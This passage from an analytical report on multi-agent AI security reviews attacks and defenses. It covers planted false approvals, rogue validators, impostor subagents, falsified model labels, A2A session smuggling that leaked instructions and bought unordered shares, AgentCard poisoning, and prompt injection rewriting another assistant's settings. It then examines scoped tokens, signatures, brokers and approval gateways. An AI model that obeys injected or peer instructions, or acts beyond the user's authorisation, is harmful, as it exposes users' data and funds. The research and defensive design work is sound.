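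The Researcher cannot access the database, but the Validator reads its summary, and the Executor acts on the Validator's approval. An attacker who can plant a document for the Researcher to find therefore has an indirect route to the database. The document contains a false claim that the action the attacker wants has already passed review, and the Researcher repeats the claim in its summary without giving the source. If the Validator accepts the claim, the Executor becomes a confused deputy and uses its own access for the attacker.

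Safin and colleagues tested this attack, which they call agent hijacking. In a harsher test, they replaced the Validator with a routine that approved tasks without calling the model. They call this second attack memory poisoning because the agents pass their results through shared memory, but the Validator had in effect become a rogue agent. The attacker also held the secret key used to sign approvals.

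### Bypassed reviews and unsafe actions

Many tests of agents record only whether an attack achieved its goal. If a later check blocks the attack, such a test can't show whether the agent under attack resisted it. Safin and colleagues therefore used two measures:

- Judgment Bypass Rate = unsafe tasks under attack in which the Validator's genuine review was skipped or bypassed ÷ all unsafe tasks under attack.
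- Unsafe Action Rate = unsafe tasks whose action the Executor carried out ÷ all unsafe tasks.

The experiment used 60 tasks, 24 unsafe and 36 safe, each run three times per condition, for 72 unsafe and 108 safe trials in each condition. In half of the conditions, the Executor required a signed token tied to the task for each approval and consulted a policy oracle, a separate program that looks up whether the rules allow the action on that data.

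| Attack | Executor's checks | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe Action Rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With the checks on, the rogue Validator approved every unsafe task, but the Executor carried out none of them. The routine that replaced the Validator always approved, so the 100% approval rate does not measure how easily a model can be fooled.

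The 0% result shows only that the Executor enforced the rules it was given, because the policy oracle used the same labels that the researchers had used to mark tasks as unsafe. Safin and colleagues repeated the attacks with a separately written list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe action got through. But the same team wrote the tasks and both policies, and the separate list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. A company's own rules would probably have gaps. If the furniture maker's policy allowed payments of up to £10,000 to registered suppliers, a rogue orchestrator could still pay Norbury twice, though it could not pay a stranger.

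### Which check stopped the rogue Validator

Safin and colleagues ran the pipeline with both the signed token and the policy oracle, with each check alone, and with neither. The policy oracle alone did as well as both checks together, while the signed token alone did no better than no protection. They ran this comparison only once, with 60 tasks in each condition.

The token failed because the attacker held the signing key and could produce a valid signature for any approval. The researchers write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The experiment shows that the Executor needs a source of permission that the Validator does not control. It doesn't show that signing is useless, because the researchers did not test an attacker without the key, who could not have forged the token.

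### How a false approval disrupted honest work

The planted document never got an unsafe task approved, even with the Executor's checks off, but it led the Validator to reject legitimate work. The Validator blocked 64 of the 108 safe trials with the checks off and 53 with them on. The checks act only after the Validator has approved a task, so they cannot explain the difference, which Safin and colleagues attribute to variation in the model's judgement. An attacker seeking only to cause disruption could have stopped about half of the pipeline's legitimate work this way.

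The researchers then added an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer is another call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that another agent has already reviewed or approved the task. It cannot approve or block anything. With the Observer in place, the share of safe tasks that the Validator wrongly blocked fell from 49.1% (53 trials) to 7.4% (8 trials).

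But the Observer also raised the Judgment Bypass Rate from 0% to 4.2%, or three of the 72 unsafe trials. Safin and colleagues suggest that the obvious forgery had made the Validator suspicious of everything, and that without it the Validator weighed each task more carefully and sometimes judged wrongly. The policy oracle stopped all three actions. In a pipeline that relied on the Validator alone, adding the Observer would have let through more honest work but also a few unsafe actions.

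The Observer removed the false claim in 97.2% of the attacked trials and removed nothing from 60 clean cases. These figures may not hold against a more careful attacker, because the planted approval was blatant. The researchers also tested only one model.

### Whether a model obeys a peer more readily than a user

The Validator's suspicion contrasts with an earlier result in which every model tested obeyed another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models available in mid-2025 would install malware on the computer they were running on. The instruction came directly from a user, from hidden text in a document, or from an agent that had read the document and passed the instruction to a second agent with command-line access.

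Seventeen of the models installed the malware when the user asked, fifteen when the document told them to, and all eighteen when the other agent asked. Llama 4 refused both the user's and the document's instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B refused only the document's. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people.

The evidence for this is weaker than the 100% figure suggests. The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once in up to 18 runs, so a model that gave in once counts the same as one that always gave in. The results therefore cannot show which source the fifteen models that failed all three tests obeyed most readily, which leaves only three models for the comparison.

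The tests also differed in more than the sender. The second agent's only job was to execute instructions from the first, and it received the bare command without the persuasive text that surrounded the command in the other tests. That text may have alerted the models that refused. A cleaner experiment would give one agent the same job and wording each time and change only the stated source.

The result still matters for design, because real pipelines often combine a specialised agent with a short order from another agent. Harnesses typically deliver such orders under the user tag, so the receiving model may not identify the sender as a peer. In that case, it isn't trusting a peer more than a user.

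### Accepting whatever answers in an agent's place

An orchestrator that calls a mail agent usually assumes that any reply came from that agent. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* that current frameworks identify an agent by its position in the workflow, with no credential to confirm it. Retries are especially vulnerable because, when a call fails, the orchestrator calls the same position again and accepts the next reply even if a different program sent it.

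Bappy and colleagues looked for this weakness in 147 recorded runs of agents answering research questions and repairing software. They found it in 77, although all 147 had received a perfect security score in the benchmark they came from. In 45 runs, agents repeated failed tool calls without confirming that the retry had reached the same endpoint. Nobody was attacking these systems, so the runs show opportunities for impersonation, not actual cases.

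The researchers then built a pipeline of ten agents, including a planner, two researchers, a coder and several reviewers, and ran it on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. In the impersonation attack, they replaced some of the agents with impostors, up to two of three working in parallel. They counted the attack as successful if later agents accepted the impostor's output and passed it on, which happened in 76% to 78% of attempts, depending on the model.

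Impersonation reduced the accuracy of the final answers less than the other attacks did, because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the false content. Even so, the pipeline rarely recovered from it. The highest recovery rate for any model and attack was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against impersonation. In a related attack, a subagent gave only one false but confident answer, and the orchestrator accepted it without comparing it with others. This attack worked 79% to 83% of the time.

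Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the architecture and that changing the model barely matters. The narrow range for impersonation supports this, but their mathematical argument adds little, because it defines a successful attack as one that violates a rule the pipeline doesn't enforce and then observes that the definition contains no term for the model.

Some of their figures also conflict. They call prompt injection the most effective of their four attacks, yet its reported range of 61% to 72% is the lowest. Running three versions of each of the four attacks on 20 tasks and three models would make 720 runs, but they report 1,080. The general finding that nothing checked the impostors is more reliable than the exact rates.

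### Trusting a subagent for its model name

An orchestrator choosing a subagent for a job may see labels showing which model each one runs on, whether that model is powerful or cheaper, and whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. An attacker may be able to change these labels, so *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested how much they affect the choice.

Mao and colleagues' benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks. In each task, the orchestrator has four subagents, and the researchers secretly give one of them a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so it has to authorise a subagent to do so. The researchers ran eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3, in up to three harnesses each. This gave 16 combinations of model and harness and 27,826 valid runs.

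In one run, a user asked the orchestrator to free disk space with a cleaning tool that would delete every cache folder. The labels falsely showed a subagent running on an outside model as a member of the orchestrator's model family. The orchestrator let that subagent run the tool, while the subagent that actually belonged to the family only inspected the script. Another subagent checked the work after the folders were gone.

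The next table gives the results for the eight orchestrators that ran in the OpenCode harness.

| What the label misstated | What the researchers measured | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Model family | Risky subagent's response governed the action taken | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | Risky subagent received part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
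| Powerful or cheaper model | Orchestrator called the risky subagent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |

False labels strongly affected which subagents the orchestrator consulted and had a smaller effect on what it finally did. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the set of subagents changes along with the label in the paired examples that Mao and colleagues print.

When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice 72.0% of the time on average, ranging from 48.0% to 100% across the 16 combinations. Mao and colleagues classed only 760 of the valid runs as cases where the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, so this failure was uncommon overall. They used another language model to judge the runs, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96.

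Consulting more subagents helped only partly. When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in 25.0%. When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and corrected itself before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it corrected itself afterwards.

These results weaken the claim by Bappy and colleagues that the model hardly matters. Within OpenCode, orchestrators stuck with contradicted advice from 48.6% of the time for GPT-5.6-Sol to 100% for Kimi K2.6. End-of-run harm scores ranged from 12.6 for Kimi K3 to 34.3 for GLM-4.7. Yet Kimi K3 stuck with contradicted advice 92.0% of the time, so a low harm score does not mean that an orchestrator weighs its subagents' advice well.

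### A hostile agent from another company

A company that controls every agent in its pipeline can at least decide which ones to install, but Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for connecting agents that belong to different organisations. Google proposed it in April 2025 (Kong, Lin et al., *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, 2025). Each agent publishes an AgentCard, a description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to decide whether to send it work.

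Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling on agents connected this way. A financial assistant could look up a user's portfolio and buy or sell shares. It sent requests for market news to a research assistant, which the researchers had made malicious. Unit 42's *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of the report, says the financial assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the research assistant on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

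A2A lets two agents hold a conversation and remember its earlier turns. The research assistant used this to ask follow-up questions before it delivered the news. In one demonstration, seemingly harmless questions led the financial assistant to gradually disclose its instructions, its list of tools and the user's chat history. In the other, the research assistant presented extra steps as part of the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

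Unit 42 gives no success rate and had not seen the attack in real use. It attributes the problem to the trust between the agents and found no flaw in A2A itself. It mainly recommends confirming sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. It also suggests recording the purpose of the user's request at the start and ending the conversation if the other agent departs from it. This check would probably catch a share purchase during a request for news, but it might miss a clarifying question that sounded relevant.

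Kolhe (2026), who works on agent security at Okta, uses the same case in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* to argue that permissions should narrow each time one agent delegates to another. He writes that the research assistant inherited access to the financial assistant's trading tool. In Unit 42's set-up, however, the research assistant had only a web search tool, and the financial assistant placed the order with its own authority. Narrowing the research assistant's permissions would therefore not have stopped the purchase, but limiting the financial assistant, for example by requiring the user to confirm each order, would have.

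An outside agent can also attack before any conversation begins. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes how an AgentCard can contain hidden instructions. If the software copies the card's text straight into the receiving model's context, the model may follow those instructions and send user data to an attacker. Unit 42 warns that a trusted agent may change its card or its behaviour after other companies have connected to it.

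### Which peers a signature exposes

If the mail agent signed its messages with a secret key, the orchestrator could check that each message came from a holder of that key and that nobody had altered it in transit. The table shows what this check would reveal in the cases above.

| Sender of the message | Case | Would checking the signature expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor answering in an agent's place | Bappy and colleagues | Yes, unless the impostor has the agent's key |
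| A subagent shown under a false model name | Mao and colleagues | Yes, if a trusted party has signed the true name |
| A real agent repeating a false claim from a document | Safin and colleagues, the Researcher | No |
| A rogue agent with a valid signing key | Safin and colleagues, the Validator | No |
| An outside agent that its operator made malicious | Unit 42 | No, though it could identify the agent |

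A signature can therefore reveal a forged peer but not a compromised one. If a false email misleads the mail agent, the agent's software will sign the resulting summary like any other. Unit 42 recommends signed AgentCards to prevent impersonation and leave a reliable record, but acknowledges that they cannot stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. The record would still help an investigator find which agent sent the false message.

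Confirming an identity can do harm if the orchestrator takes it as a reason to trust the advice. Mao and colleagues tested this with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator, giving it proof that the subagents' labels were genuine in one version and hiding the labels in another. Proof raised the harm score from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode and from 20.6 to 23.4 in the Pi harness, with almost no change in OpenClaw (16.7 to 16.9). Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements but slightly raised the harm score in two of the three harnesses. The experiment covers one model, and it doesn't show that companies should leave agents unidentified. The harness could check each subagent's identity and withhold the model name from the orchestrator, which doesn't need the name to judge the answer.

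Some attacks between agents involve no messages, so signing messages would not prevent them. Kolhe describes a weakness that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in September 2025, in which two coding assistants worked on the same project files. An attacker could use prompt injection to make Copilot rewrite the settings file that tells Claude which tools to load. Claude would then run the attacker's code the next time someone used it, and could change Copilot's settings too. Both assistants are genuine, and Copilot sends Claude no request that it could refuse. To prevent this, the developer would have to stop each assistant from writing to the other's settings.

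## What signed identities and restricted tokens stop, and what they miss

Restricting an agent's credentials can limit the harm it does if it is compromised, even if nobody notices the compromise. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) studies how much protection this gives by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, then examining what the attacker can do with the agent's identity and permissions. The assumption is pessimistic for recent models, which training has made much harder to hijack, but attackers who keep adapting still succeed some of the time.

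### Assuming that the attacker controls the model

Dantuluri and Sundi consider four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injection that gives the agent more permissions than its task needs, and a compromised subagent with too much access. They use these to derive eight properties that a safe system needs, then check which existing standards provide them.

Some of those standards are general-purpose. SPIFFE gives running programs short-lived identities that renew automatically. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let any holder add limits to a token but never remove them. The table gives Dantuluri and Sundi's reading of nine standards.

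| Property | What it requires | Standards that fully provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every agent's authority leads back to a person's permission | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Narrowing | Each handover can only reduce permissions | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tokens tied to their holder | A copied token is useless elsewhere | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short life | Tokens expire soon | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
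| Automatic key replacement | Stolen keys stop working | SPIFFE |
| Prompt revocation | Cancelled authority stops working everywhere | None |
| Tamper-evident records | Every sensitive action has a traceable author | None |
| Decisions outside the model | A hijacked model cannot grant itself access | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

They consider the last property the most important, since an attacker who controls the model also controls any permission check that the model makes.

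Dantuluri and Sundi also examined MCP and three toolkits for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. The three toolkits provided none of the eight properties by default, and MCP provided some. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic also found that LangGraph does not, by default, check the actual values in each tool call before running it.

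These toolkits are not presented as permission controls, and developers can add their own checks. Dantuluri and Sundi also built a typical agent system without any of the eight properties, so its failure against all four attacks was certain. Their ratings involve judgement too. In one table they rate MCP as having partial key replacement and revocation but no audit records, and in the other they rate it the reverse. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls agents' permissions.

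### Restricting where a token works and who can use it

The OAuth standard RFC 8707 limits a token to one service. Suppose the furniture maker's payment agent needs a token for its accounting connector. The agent names the connector both when it asks the authorization server for permission and when it collects the token. The server records that name in the token, and the connector rejects any token that names a different service. If the connector's operator kept a copy of the token and tried it at the bank, the bank would reject it.

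Limiting a token to one service stops a dishonest or compromised service from reusing it elsewhere, but doesn't stop a thief from using it at the intended service. The intruder in the Drift breach used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, so limiting them to Salesforce would not have helped.

RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, is the basis for delegation, in which the token names both Ines and the agent acting for her. To get such a token for the bank, the payment agent sends the authorization server one token that represents Ines and another that proves its own identity. If several agents passed the task along, the standard requires the bank to consider only the current one when it decides on access, and the earlier names are kept for the record. The server may give the new token fewer permissions than the old one, but the standard does not require this, so Dantuluri and Sundi rate it only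 partial on narrowing permissions.

RFC 9449, known as DPoP, ties a token to a cryptographic key. A 2025 Internet-Draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, divides the process into obtaining a token tied to a key and proving control of that key when using the token. The payment agent creates a public key and a matching private key, which it keeps to itself. When it requests a token, it signs a short statement with the private key, and the authorization server records a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The agent then signs a new statement for every request, covering the address, the type of request and the time. The bank checks that each signature matches the fingerprint in the token.

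Someone who finds this token in a log file cannot use it without the private key, but an attacker who can run code on the agent's computer may be able to use the key there. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed a version of this weakness in their own system, where a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the identity of the program it belonged to.

### Signing messages between agents

The payment agent also needs to know whether a task came from the orchestrator. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends mutual TLS for this. TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites, usually proves only the server's identity. With mutual TLS, both sides present a certificate and prove they hold its private key before either sends a message.

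Mutual TLS protects one connection at a time. A summary sent from the mail agent to the payment agent through the orchestrator crosses two connections, and the orchestrator could alter it in between. Budzyn and colleagues therefore add a signature that travels with the message, so the payment agent could check that the summary has not changed since the mail agent signed it.

They also propose certificates that expire quickly and renew automatically. If the company discovers that an agent is compromised, it can refuse to renew the certificate, but the old one keeps working until it expires. Cutting the agent off at once would require every receiver to check a list of cancelled identities before accepting a connection. Another drawback is the size of signatures designed to resist quantum computers. One of the new standards uses 2,420 to 4,627 bytes per signature, compared with 64 for a common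 current type. Budzyn and colleagues expect this to matter most on slow links, such as those to drones.

Even a certificate that is perfectly protected may identify less than a company assumes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies the running machine or container, but not which model it runs or how that model behaves. If somebody replaced the orchestrator's model with a malicious one on the same machine, the certificate would still be valid.

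### Tying an approval to one exact action

Under European payment rules, the approval code for an online payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and changing either one cancels the code. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to any action an agent takes.

In a system called ASU, the agent sends its proposed tool call to a gateway, a separate program on a computer the agent cannot otherwise access. The gateway converts the call into a standard form and calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any detail of the call changes. It then shows the details to a person on their phone. If they approve, a passkey on the phone signs the digest, and the gateway carries out the call it stored earlier. If the agent sends different arguments after the approval, it gets an error.

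The gateway needs to write the description that the person sees, because a compromised agent can leave out details. In one test, a compromised agent was supposed to email a report to its user's boss but added a hidden copy to another address. Kodathala and colleagues showed this action to 15 current language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, which omitted the hidden copy, but refused when they saw the gateway's version, which listed both recipients.

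Many common toolkits do not tie approvals to actions this closely. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten, counting two approval methods separately where a toolkit had both. In the eight cases they could measure, three approvals covered exactly the action that ran, one covered it partly, and four let someone change the action after the person had agreed. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question in a form. In one test, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through once the user accepted. MCP's documentation directs sensitive requests to a different mode.

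### What MCP and Agent2Agent require

MCP did not require authentication when it was released in November 2024, and its rules have tightened since. The current rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026. Agent2Agent has reached version 1.0.

| Protection | MCP | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who is calling | Optional | Required, by the methods the receiving agent declares |
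| Token limited to one service (RFC 8707) | Required when a server uses MCP's authorization rules | Left to the method the agent chooses |
| Both identities in the token (RFC 8693) | Not among the standards MCP lists | Left to the method the agent chooses |
| Token tied to a key (RFC 9449) | Not among the standards MCP lists | Left to the method the agent chooses, which can include mutual TLS |

An MCP client, the part of the agent's software that connects to servers, must name the server it wants a token for. That server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass tokens on to other services. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that limiting a token to one server works only when the authorization server supports it. The tokens are still bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen one at the server it was meant for.

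The rules also let a token gain permissions over time. If the payment agent has a token for reading invoices and needs to make a payment, the server requires an additional permission. The client is supposed to request it together with all the earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose access it may need later. The agent ends up with a token that can both read and pay, so its permissions grow instead of narrowing at each step. The rules advise clients to ask only for what they need.

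Descope, which sells login software, counts six new requirements in the July revision and says that they formalise existing good practice. One addresses attacks that trick a client into believing a reply came from a different authorization server. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that the attacker doesn't need to break any encryption to do this. The client must now compare the server's name in the reply with the one it recorded at the start, although authorization servers do not yet have to include the name. MCP also offers two optional extensions, one for programs that run without a user and one that lets a company's login system manage employees' access. According to Model Context Protocol, neither is active by default.

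Agent2Agent leaves more decisions to each operator. Production systems must use encrypted connections, and according to ai-era.pages.dev's *A2A Protocol*, a server must authenticate every request using the methods declared in its AgentCard, such as API keys, OAuth or mutual TLS. But specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists both the card's security methods and its signature as optional fields. A company can therefore publish an unsigned card, leaving other agents no signature to verify. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, adds that even a trusted card does not determine what its agent is allowed to do. The operator still has to check credentials and restrict which outside agents its own agents can reach.

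The US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization for comment. The paper contains no requirements.

### How live MCP servers check their callers

MCP leaves authentication optional. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many operators use it. Using two search engines that index internet-connected devices and services, they found 28,715 possible MCP servers and sent each one the message that normally opens an MCP connection. They kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one mistake.

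| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, so the 40% figure is not the share of servers that expose private data. One was a company's internal customer database, which its operators had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers do not say how many open servers they examined, so the survey can't show how common such cases are.

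They also tested servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws across the 119 they could test fully, with at least one in each. The most common kind, which affected 96.6% of these servers, was in how new programs register with the authorization server. Many servers let any program register itself and choose the address where the server sends the code that can be exchanged for a token. They don't check whether the program and its address belong to a trusted party. An attacker can therefore register a program with their own address and send a victim a link. The victim logs in on the real page, and the code goes to the attacker.

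Zhou and colleagues tested only the 119 MCP servers that allow self-registration, because testing the others would have required registering by hand each time. They also had to exclude 316 with strict company access controls, which may be better protected. The high rate of registration flaws therefore describes servers that let strangers register, and should not be applied to all 2,428 that use OAuth. The researchers confirmed the flaws without taking any real user's data, so they did not carry out complete attacks.

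The survey came out in May 2026, two months before MCP's current rules. Those rules discourage self-registration but still allow it for compatibility. They recommend identifying a program by a web address that its developer controls, where the authorization server can look up the program's details. Existing servers will not change until their operators update them.

### A token for one supplier, €500 and ten minutes

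Dantuluri and Sundi combined several of these protections in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. When one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that has fewer permissions and is tied to the receiving agent's identity. The broker checks the token before every tool call and never calls a model.

The broker blocked all four of the researchers' attacks and another 11 aimed at the broker itself, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The researchers also simulated 2,000 cases of a compromised subagent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. The subagent could perform all 8,100 with an ordinary bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The researchers acknowledge that the size of this gap depends on how many actions they included. The more useful finding is that adding tools to the system does not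 increase what a subagent can do with a token limited to its task. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. The researchers have not yet tried the broker with a live model or inside any of the toolkits they examined.

The furniture maker could use a similar design. Suppose Norbury sends a bill for €500 from a sawmill that invoices in euros. Ines approves the payment on her phone, where a program outside the agents' control shows her the amount and Norbury's account number from the supplier register. The authorization server then issues a token to the payment agent with these limits:

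- It works only at the bank's payment interface.
- It names Ines as the person whose authority is in use and the payment agent as the one using it.
- It allows payment only to the account in Norbury's register entry.
- It allows €500 in total, for this invoice only.
- It expires after ten minutes and works only with the payment agent's key.

The three OAuth standards cover the bank, the two names and the key. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry details such as the payee and the amount, but the bank has to understand and enforce them. The bank also has to track what it has already paid, because if it only compared each payment with €500, the agent could make the same payment several times before the token expired. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in a reference version of the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments by agents. Its spending limit applied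 to the total only if the developer's software tracked earlier payments.

| Attack | What the limits prevent | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forged message | Payment to anyone else, or above €500 | Make the agent pay Norbury too early, or abandon the payment |
| Replayed stolen token | Any use without the agent's key | Use the token from the agent's own computer, within the same limits |
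| Poisoned memory | Payment to an account number from the agent's notes | Prompt a request to pay the same bill again |
| Compromised peer | Any expansion of this token | Invent a bill, or misuse a broader permission the peer already has |

The attacker might forge an email saying that Ines has approved a payment to another supplier. The payment agent may accept it, but the bank will refuse the payment because the token covers only payments to Norbury. If the message instead claims to come from the orchestrator, the payment agent's software can reject it for lack of a valid signature. An attacker who gets text into the agent's context could still disrupt the payment, because restricting a token can't make the agent do its job.

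A thief who copies the token from a log file doesn't have the key, and would gain little anyway because the money could go only to Norbury. Malicious software on the payment agent's computer is more serious because it can use the key and wait for new tokens. Each token is limited to one approved bill, but the software could go on interfering for as long as it stayed on the machine.

The poisoned memory is the false note that Norbury has changed banks. The token stops this attack only because the account number comes from the supplier register. If the authorization server took the number from the orchestrator's notes instead, it would issue a valid token for the thief's account, and every later check would succeed. Ines might notice the unfamiliar number on her phone, especially if the program flagged it as a new payee, as Kodathala and colleagues' system does. An attacker who can edit the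 register can redirect the payment without deceiving any agent.

The damage a compromised orchestrator can do depends on its permissions. If Ines approves each bill herself, it can only submit a false one for her approval. If she has given it a week's permission to pay any registered supplier up to £10,000, it can request a series of narrow tokens, all of them valid. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, an agent can pass on only the permissions it already has, which protects the company from agents further down the chain but not from the orchestrator that holds the broad permission. Safin and colleagues' pipeline needed an independent source of permission for the same reason.

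### When valid credentials carry out an unwanted action

The main objection to relying on these standards is that valid credentials show who is acting and what they may do, but not whether the user wanted a particular action. For example, a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, meant that text a stranger entered in a SharePoint form could lead an agent to collect customer data and email it to the stranger (CVE-2026-21520). The agent used connections its owner had authorised, so checking its identity or tokens would have found nothing wrong.

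The objection also applies to Dantuluri and Sundi's results. They report that their broker blocks the confused deputy attack, but it can do so only when the unintended action falls outside the agent's permissions. If an agent may read customers' records and email customers, an attacker can still make it email one customer's record to another. Limiting permissions makes such attacks rarer and less harmful, but cannot eliminate them unless the agent is permitted only one action.

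One response is to set permissions separately for each task. Dantuluri and Sundi describe two systems that do this. Progent checks every tool call against rules that can tighten during a task but loosen only with the user's approval. PAuth works out the permissions from the user's request, so a service can check whether a value came from the task or from an attacker's text. With such limits, a Copilot Studio agent whose task was to file a form would have had no permission to send email.

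This works best when the request already contains the important details. "Pay Norbury €500 for this invoice" gives the system everything it needs, but Ines asked the orchestrator to pay whatever falls due this week, without naming a supplier or an amount. The system has to get both from somewhere else, and if it uses the invoices, an attacker can influence the permissions by sending one. Someone at the company therefore has to maintain a trusted source, such as the supplier register, and decide in advance how large a payment each supplier may receive. These limits have to be high enough to allow real payments, but higher limits give less protection.

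Another defense is to track where each piece of data came from. As Dantuluri and Sundi describe it, CaMeL plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone, keeps the agent to that plan, and labels the data it handles. FIDES labels data for secrecy and reliability and applies its rules outside the model. At the furniture maker, such a system could label Norbury's new account number as text from an email and refuse to send a payment to it. In the Copilot Studio case, it could have refused to let text from a public form decide where customer data went.

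Like a strict memory filter, the rule blocks a supplier's real change of bank along with a false one, so a person has to decide whether the change is real. The labels also have to stay attached to the data at every step, including when a memory system condenses an email into a short fact.

Human approval can settle such cases if the person sees the real action and reads it. Kodathala and colleagues tested both conditions with simulated approvers and language models, but not with real people. When a compromised agent misdescribed its actions, the attack succeeded 54% of the time against an approver who saw only the agent's description, and 3% of the time against one who compared the gateway's version with the task. The gateway also displayed the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The attack still succeeded 54% of the time against a simulated approver who believed that explanation.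 Removing the box reduced this to 5%.

Repeated requests wear down an approver's attention. In the audit of toolkits, none of the seven cases that Kodathala and colleagues could test limited the number of requests an agent could make. Their own system does limit requests, but an agent that flooded the approver still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Letting people approve similar actions in advance reduces the number of requests, but one careless approval then also covers later actions. With a simulated approver who sometimes agreed without reading, this raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70%.

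Some companies already use models as approvers, which avoids fatigue. The 15 models refused 30% of attacks when given only the agent's description, and 98% with the gateway's version. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, but mostly because the test used placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those cases, the figure would have been about 2%. They refused fewer attacks, 88%, when the attacker had openly substituted a plausible value, such as a reasonable-looking account number. At the furniture maker, neither a model nor Ines could recognise a false account number by sight. They would need to check it, for example against the supplier register or by phoning Norbury.
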